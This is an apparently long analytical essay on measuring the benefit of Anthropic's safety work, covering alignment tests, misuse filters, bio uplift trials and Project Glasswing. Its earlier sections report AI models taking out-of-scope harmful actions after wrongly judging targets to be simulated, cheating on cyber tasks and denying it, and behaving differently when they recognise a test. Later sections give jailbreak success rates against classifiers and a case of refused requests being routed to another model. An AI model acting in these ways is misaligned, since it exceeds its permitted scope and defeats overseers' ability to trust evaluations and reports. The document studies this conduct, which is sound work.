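It is unclear whether models behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July exercise as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If a model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, it could behave worse in a test than in ordinary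 use.

Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in comparisons by both Anthropic and AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that went with thoughts of being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The same intervention on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, in the same sandbox, would show how much of the drop from 39 percent remains. The test would be imperfect because suppressing part of a model's internal activity can disturb other things too.

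Records of what models have done outside such tests help a little, because they are closer to the evidence one would want. In its September document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that the concerning actions it found occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, a billion completions could still contain up to 100,000 such actions.

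Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests, training or other internal work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. The result makes it unlikely that severe incidents were common, but the reviewer was the same kind of system as the models under suspicion.

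### Karnofsky's four difficulties

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, explains why results like these are hard to interpret. Karnofsky, who defended careful labs in the exchange about ChatGPT, wishes AI safety were like car safety. A manufacturer crashes some test cars, and the results are a good guide to real crashes. If a fault gets through anyway, there are a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI system is less reassuring.

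- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Armstrong looked unusually clean while other cyclists failed drug tests, because he was better at hiding his doping. If researchers change how they train a model and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest, or better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.
- **The King Lear problem.** Lear's daughters flattered him while he had a kingdom to give away, and turned on him once he had given it. A model may behave well as long as people can correct it or shut it down. Nobody can safely test what it would do with a real chance to take control.
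- **The lab mice problem.** Researchers study today's models to learn about later ones that can do things today's can't, much as they might study human medicine using only mice.
- **The first contact problem.** Even if AI at about the human level is safe, nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people.

All four problems apply to the sandbox result, but not equally. The lab mice problem has become less severe. When Karnofsky wrote, models were too weak to show much of the behaviour that worried people, but now they show it and researchers can study it directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 AISI found that all five models it tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The Armstrong problem has become worse, because a model capable enough to deceive is also capable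 enough to notice a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. The same rule can't apply to good behaviour, because a model hiding its intentions would also behave well. Tests are therefore better at finding danger than at showing that it has gone away, which is what an estimate of safety benefit requires. A good score can even increase risk if it leads a company to give a model access it would otherwise have withheld.

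The last two difficulties concern models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one of its limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Mythos 5 is a small example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, repeated the company's assessment that Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, posed "very low alignment risk". The behaviour that AISI caught began the next day, in tests that ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The tests therefore don't directly contradict a rating that takes safeguards into account, but they did show tendencies that Anthropic later treated as alignment failures.

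### When a safety score follows capability

Scores can improve without any safety work if they measure something that better models do better anyway. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities looked for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score per model:

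capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is the model's result on one test, rescaled so that the tests are comparable. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum captured about three-quarters of the difference. The researchers then calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with it. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always does better on the safety test, −1 means that the more capable model always does worse, and 0 means no relationship.

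Several well-known safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, each had a correlation with capability of about 0.8. A benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons had a correlation of nearly −0.9, because more capable models have more of that knowledge. The choice of measure could matter more than the topic. For calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure had a correlation above 0.9 because it also rewards correct answers, while another that mostly doesn't had a correlation of only about 0.2.

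A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the cause, so truthfulness matters even if it correlates highly with capability. But if truthfulness comes with scale, a lab that only wanted a more capable model would have got it too, and the safety team can't count all of the improvement as a benefit of its work. The study also compared existing models, so its results don't rule out that a particular safety technique raises a score beyond what capability alone would give.

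Mythos 5 was very capable but had a bad sandbox score, so the score doesn't simply follow capability. Since then, Anthropic's models have become more capable and their sandbox scores have improved, but there are too few models to separate the effect of training from the effect of capability. Test awareness makes this harder, because if more capable models are better at spotting tests, their scores can rise even when the underlying tendency hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues mostly studied models too weak for that to matter.

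Oversight of models in use could make up for unreliable tests, but it is getting harder. In May 2026 AISI published a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

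### Rivals, and the distance to catastrophe

Other labs may well have made the same improvement without Anthropic, because they face the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in other companies' models, though less prominent than in Mythos 5. Of the 19 out-of-scope actions AISI counted in July, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was therefore already doing better on this behaviour, at least in that exercise, and didn't need to learn how from Anthropic.

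Rivals also have a commercial reason to fix it, since customers want an AI agent to stay within the access they give it. A lab worried about catastrophe is more likely to make a difference by researching whether a model has hidden goals, because customers are unlikely to notice those.

The hardest part to estimate is how far the misbehaviour is from a catastrophe. AISI (2026) calls the July incident serious but says it did no real-world harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes that incident and three others to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

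People could value the same 3.1 percent sandbox result differently, depending on the catastrophe they expect. Those who expect it to come from something like this, in which an extremely capable agent tramples everything in the way of its task, should value the result highly. Those who are more afraid of a model that behaves well for years while it waits for an opportunity should value it much less, because such a model would have passed.

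Two hypothetical readers could accept the same test score and still disagree about how much the fix lowers risk. The first thinks that overreaching agents account for 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk, that 90 percent of the measured improvement is real, that it has a 50 percent chance of carrying over to the dangerous model, and that there is a 30 percent chance nobody else would have made the fix in time. By that estimate, the fix lowers catastrophe risk by about 0.27 percentage points. The second puts the risk from overreaching agents at 0.2 points and the other three figures at 30, 10 and 10 percent, which gives a reduction of 0.0006 points. Their estimates differ by a factor of 450, and the experiment with test awareness would help with only one of their four disagreements.

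### What "low" means

Anthropic does use its evidence to judge the risk of catastrophe, but it states its judgments in words rather than numbers. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is built on eight claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects nearly everything they do and that Anthropic has failed to notice.

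Four lines of evidence support that last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The strength of the argument depends on how independent these are. If they were fully independent and each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. If they all depended on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and it didn't, they could all fail together. The review covers the training process and not only the model's behaviour, so the four are at least partly independent.

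METR, the evaluator that later studied research speed inside Anthropic, raised a related doubt in March 2026 when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that parts of the reasoning needed strengthening and that test awareness might have hidden some misbehaviour from Anthropic's assessment. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a new model, and never gets it for a model it doesn't release.

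The ratings are also too coarse to reflect the effect of most research. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents of the summer. It kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and again for Mythos 5.2, although both models did far better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox test. The unchanged rating may well be right, since the test covers only a small part of the risk and the newer models are more capable. Still, one of the company's most visible improvements did not change its published estimate.

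Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, more bluntly calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then somebody decides whether they have crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz adds that this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. However, two parties can both call a risk low while assigning it very different probabilities.

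### How far apart informed people are

When researchers have asked for percentages, the answers have differed enormously. The largest organised attempt to reconcile them was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and read each other's arguments, with a financial incentive to write persuasive ones, but they still disagreed at the end.

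The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks looking for the reasons they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

| Question | More worried group (median) | Less worried group (median) |
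|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 3% | Superforecasters, 0.38% |
| 2022: AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI experts, 12% | Superforecasters, 2.1% |
| 2023: AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2023: AI has extremely bad effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Surprisingly, the two groups' estimates over a thousand years nearly agreed (bottom row), so much of the dispute was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such damage. If a sceptic gave a figure of 0.12 percent mainly because they expected that to take a long time, the speed of progress since then is a good reason to raise it.

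Neither study was designed to represent the whole field, and the participants in the 2023 study took part because they disagreed. A broader survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI professionals and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. So some of the people who disagree have never encountered the other side's basic arguments.

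That can't explain why specialists disagree. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the earliest alignment researchers, published a book whose title gives their view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Earlier that year *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that society would adopt AI gradually and could manage its risks much as it manages those of other technologies.

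Even colleagues who have access to the same unpublished evidence, and who may agree about almost every experiment so far, emphasize different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned but that the difficult parts will come when people can no longer check a model's work and training rewards it for pursuing goals over long periods. Two months later Jan Leike, who also leads alignment research there, wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. He pointed to improving audit results and the prospect that AI will do much of the research.

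### Why the evidence has moved people so little

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In 2023, the worried group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Suppose both groups learn of a result that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each group multiplies its odds by three, so the worried group goes to 43 percent and the sceptics to 0.36 percent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has doubled in percentage points. To reach 20 percent, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely in the dangerous case, or five independent results as strong as the first.

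Alignment research seldom produces evidence that strong, and the two groups may disagree about what the evidence shows. People who expect training to work will see the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent as success, while people who expect models to learn to recognise tests will see it as failure and take the 43 percent of audit transcripts as confirmation. Both groups can end up more confident in their original views.

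The tournament's short-term forecasts don't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked those forecasts and found that both the superforecasters and the AI experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts did better on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was not related to how much existential risk they expected. Predicting how capable AI will become is also a different skill from predicting whether people will be able to control it.

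Participants in the 2023 study looked for questions that would settle the dispute within a few years. The best one they found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, and they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Nobody wants to make most of the observations that would decide the dispute, such as what AI does when it has a real opportunity to take control.

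### A method that other labs took up

The best reply to all this is that a safety benefit leaves some evidence. When one lab's research changes what another lab does, outsiders can use the papers' dates and citations to follow the influence about as well as they can follow competition between products. They can use the same method to check Andy Matuschak's doubt in 2023 about whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's published work.

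Sparse autoencoders are a well-documented case. A language model represents what it is working on as long lists of numbers, and each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a list x as a sum of a few "features" out of a very large set:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features used, roughly |x − reconstruction|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), where a larger λ makes the network use fewer features. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular city or a mistake in computer code.

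Anthropic showed this on a tiny model in *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. In June, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, citing Anthropic's work. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its open models. So within ten months, Anthropic's two main rivals had spent substantial computing power on a safety method that Anthropic had helped develop. This is much better evidence that other labs adopt the work than an anecdote about hiring.

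It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without Anthropic. Researchers at Conjecture had posted early results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022, and a group including one of them published a paper on applying the method to language models about three weeks before Anthropic did. The method was evidently coming anyway. But the Conjecture researchers were building on an Anthropic paper from September 2022 about how models represent many concepts with few numbers. Anthropic also had the money to show that the method worked on a large commercial model. It probably sped up adoption by some months. Months would be a sensible unit for this kind of benefit, but nobody has published an estimate.

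Adoption also doesn't show that the method makes anyone safer. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested them for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. On unfamiliar kinds of request, the autoencoders did worse than a much simpler detector that looks for one direction in the model's activations. OpenAI had more success with them three months later, when it studied why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Using a sparse autoencoder, the team found a feature associated with a toxic persona that predicted the misbehaviour. It also found that a few hundred good training examples were enough to reverse the misbehaviour.

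The OpenAI result is about as direct a path as anyone has documented from one lab's published safety research to another lab's understanding of a real alignment failure, and every step is dated. But how much it lowers risk, in percentage points, depends on whether OpenAI's ordinary tests would have missed that kind of failure, and whether the models that could cause a catastrophe will fail in the same way.

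## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse: prevented harm that can partly be counted

Anthropic can keep better records of its work against misuse than of its alignment research. Someone who wants Claude's help with a weapon or a cyberattack has to ask for it, so the company can log the request, refuse it and sometimes find out who sent it. It can also pay people to plan dangerous work on paper, give only some of them access to the model, and compare the plans.

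### Do people plan better with the model?

Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from a model "uplift". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

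TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that participants did "significantly" better with Opus 4 than with Google or earlier models. Their average score was about 2.5 times the control group's, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic then released Opus 4 with stricter protections that it had never used before, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this step "precautionary and provisional", because the company wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections.

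A later trial shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of success from such scores. In early 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Help available | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
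| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But people with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, possibly because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours. With groups this small, a difference of one failure could also be luck.

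Nobody wrote a protocol without critical failures, so the trial can't directly show how much the model raises the chance of success. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 would mean that about 0.03 percent of protocols had none, and an average of 4.3 would mean about 0.7 percent, 27 times as many. If everyone gets stuck on the same few hard steps, the chance could be close to zero with either model. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts.

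For Mythos 5, the strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using AI and asked each pair to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

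Anthropic concluded that the model might have made up for the missing expertise. That is plausible, but if all six pairs were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is therefore some evidence against a large specialist advantage, but not enough to estimate its size precisely. Because no pair worked without the model, the time saved is the graders' estimate.

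In a separate trial, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic judged the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the company's assessment of the next version, recommended larger human trials and independent risk assessments.

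### What the filters stop

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what people ask Claude and what it answers, and block anything that looks dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for an early version of the filters. Of 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around Claude's rules, 86 percent worked without the filters and 4.4 percent worked with them. The filters also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to beat the filters, and four got through all eight levels. The share of attackers a filter stops therefore depends on how skilled and persistent they are.

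These error rates also make the number of blocked requests a poor measure of prevented attacks. Suppose 10 million people each send one request, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A filter with those rates would block nine or ten of the attackers' requests, along with 38,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that at least 95 percent of sessions would stay with Fable 5. In August, better filters cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Counting each rerouted question as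 a prevented attack would imply that the update removed most of the benefit, although it mainly let through harmless questions.

A test of a filter's accuracy also doesn't cover traffic that never goes through the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Contractors are, however, easier to identify than anonymous customers.

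The most detailed account of real attempts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes five cases in which scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, used Claude for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons:

- In the first, the filters blocked every exchange connected with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the service through which the request came was back within days. The service had started sending requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.
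- In the second, the filters kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks and thousands of messages. The company thinks those models gave only limited help.
- In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the filters did not block it.
- In the last two, the work went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons and these projects involved new compounds.

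Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate the filters' success rate. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it could be that no attacks were prevented in any of the cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

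These figures all leave out misuse that nobody notices. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Anthropic could estimate total misuse the same way, by comparing what its filters flag with what its later investigations find. If a filter flagged 40 suspicious projects, a separate investigation found 30, and 24 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50, and the filter would have caught 80 percent. The estimate would probably be too low, though, because someone who disguises a project well enough to evade the filter is also more likely to evade the investigators.

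### Nine weeks of restricted access

Anthropic's other major safeguard was to delay a release. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of companies and other organisations so that they could fix their software first. The public got its first model of this class, Fable 5, nine weeks later, on June 9. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has since cited the delay and the biology filters in the company's defence.

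Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results up to May 22. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and published what happened at each stage:

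| Open-source flaws by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Few safety measures have data this good. People checked more than a quarter of the serious flaws the model found and confirmed that nine in ten of those were real. But only 75 of the reported flaws had been patched, partly because the maintainers were overwhelmed, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

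A patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it. Before AI could do this work, that was fairly unlikely for any single flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of a collection of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, outsiders would have found about four of the 75. The rate should be much higher once attackers have models like Mythos, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other companies to build within 6 to 12 months. Most of the patches' value therefore depends on that forecast.

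The delay may also have been too short. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company had moved on from restricting the model to a handful of organisations. The safeguards may have been almost ready on June 2. Testers found them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break, and Fable 5 redirects cybersecurity requests to an older model. In September, Anthropic said it had found malicious cyber activity on its weaker models but none on any Fable or Mythos model. That is encouraging, but it covers only the activity Anthropic could detect.

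### An estimate with invented numbers

The value of the biological safeguards can be written as a product:

expected harm prevented = attempts × added chance of success × harm × share stopped × share that could not have used another model

The added chance of success is the uplift from an unfiltered model. "Expected" means the average over many possible years, most of which would have no attack. The ranges below are invented.

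| Factor | Observed or guessed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | Guessed. Anthropic sees suspicious requests but seldom knows the intent | 0.2 to 5 |
| Added chance of success | Observed for written plans, guessed for real attacks | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| Deaths from a successful attack | Guessed | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Share stopped | Observed in tests, guessed for skilled attackers | 60% to 95% |
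| Share that could not have used another model | Guessed, with a few cases observed | 10% to 40% |

With a middle value for each factor, the safeguards prevent 1 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 750 expected deaths a year. They prevent about one if every factor is at the bottom of its range and 475,000 if every factor is at the top. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 28 in either direction, from 27 to 21,000 deaths.

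The filter's success rate is the best-measured factor, and knowing it exactly would reduce the 28-fold uncertainty by less than 1 percent. Anthropic would learn much more by finding out how many people are seriously trying, or how much a good written plan helps in a laboratory.

If we leave out the number of deaths, the benefit is the reduction in the probability of a successful attack, which is 0.075 percentage points a year at the middle values. The invented range used at the start was 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points of risk per month of acceleration. With that range, a year of these safeguards would offset between about five days and seven and a half months of acceleration.

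But this calculation overstates Anthropic's benefit if the question is whether the world is better off with the company, because it compares Claude with an unfiltered Claude. Without Anthropic, there would be no Claude to misuse. At the middle values, attackers with no other model to use would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year with an unfiltered Claude. The filters prevent 750 of those, and the remaining 250 count against Anthropic. Attackers who could have used another model don't change this total, because they would use that model if Claude refused.

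Misuse safeguards make the world safer than it would be without Anthropic only if they do more than contain Claude. Rivals might adopt better filters because of Anthropic's research, or Claude might take customers from companies with weaker filters. Anthropic might also warn governments about a dangerous project it would never have seen without Claude. Glasswing is the clearest candidate for such a benefit, since a patched flaw stays patched whichever model an attacker uses. But Anthropic gets less credit if its own progress sped up rivals' development of models that attackers could use.

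### Deaths that vaccines averted

Other fields also estimate harm that didn't happen, sometimes with much better evidence. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to each country's record of deaths and vaccinations, then ran the model again without vaccines. Their estimate was the difference in deaths between the two runs.

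"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 13.7 to 15.9 million. Official counts missed many deaths, so the paper also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million, with an interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million.

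The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of data mattered more than the statistical uncertainty within either analysis. Other assumptions mattered even more. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that vaccines prevented only about 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024 (range 1.4 to 4 million), partly because they assumed that infection was much less deadly. Watson's group also assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, although rising deaths might have made them more cautious.

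The two central estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though the first covers one year and the second several. This disagreement is serious, but much smaller than the uncertainty in the invented misuse example. For both estimates, researchers could use millions of recorded deaths, and randomized trials had already shown how well the vaccines worked. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group. An uplift trial with 12 people per group can't provide similar evidence, because it has to stop at the written plan.

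### Near misses at nuclear plants

Severe nuclear accidents are rare enough that counting them isn't much use, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies near misses instead. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts take a detailed model of that plant's safety systems and mark the equipment that failed. They then calculate the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too and let the reactor core be damaged:

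score = P(core damage, given what went wrong)

For example, if an incident left two independent protections, one with a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the other 1 in 50, the score would be 1 in 5,000. The NRC classes an incident as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC scored that incident at about 6 in 1,000.

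Near misses like these can give warning of serious accidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the operators recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in a similar way at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

The scores depend on models, which can leave out causes of failure that nobody has thought of. But engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail at about a hundred broadly similar reactors. They also largely agree on how a series of failures can damage a reactor's core. People estimating the risk of AI misuse have some of these advantages, but those estimating the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, have almost none.

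| | COVID-19 vaccines | US nuclear plants | AI misuse | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable units | Millions of people in many countries | About a hundred reactors | Many cyberattacks, very few biological ones | One world |
| Frequent precursors | Infections and hospital admissions | Several in most years | Many in cyber, ambiguous ones in biology | Some, but people dispute what they are precursors of |
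| Agreed causal model | Largely | Largely | In outline, without agreed probabilities | No |

Cyber misuse is the most similar to the nuclear case. Companies and governments investigate many breaches, and they can often tell which defences failed and which held. For ordinary thefts and shutdowns, at least, an analyst could score a blocked attack by the chance that the remaining defences would have failed. Scoring a cyberattack that could have killed huge numbers of people would be harder, because no such attack has ever happened to check the estimate against. In biology, analysts would often be unable to tell whether a blocked request was a near miss or part of a vaccine project.

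Some AI incidents look like precursors of a takeover, such as Mythos 5's out-of-scope actions in AISI's July exercise. To score that incident as the NRC would, an analyst would need the probability that every remaining protection would also have failed, including monitoring, people's ability to cut off access, and whatever in the model's training kept it from going further. People who think the model was merely overeager would score the incident close to zero, while those who see a general willingness to ignore limits would score it much higher. There are no failure records to show which score is more accurate.

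Multiplying ordinary failure rates would also be misleading for both kinds of AI risk. That calculation assumes failures are independent, as when a pump is no more likely to break while its backup is down for repairs. A human attacker or an AI system trying to take control might wait for a gap in the defences.

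## Verdicts on Anthropic as a whole and how they treat the benefits

Nobody has failure records for AI takeover, but people still have to decide whether to work for Anthropic, invest in it or campaign against it. Several have published a verdict on the company's net impact, or something close to one. None of them estimated both the benefits and the harms in percentage points, and they handled the benefits they couldn't quantify in different ways. Some left them out, and others listed them without saying how large they were. Amodei pointed to what the benefits had cost the company, and one forum user scored the company as a whole.

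### Verdicts that leave the benefits out

A long critical essay from 2025 describes the researchers who went on to lead Anthropic as "moderate accelerationists". It focuses largely on their earlier work at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The critic cites the journalist Karen Hao's reporting that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people called a model large if it took a few dozen. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's circle responsible for removing most of the obstacles.

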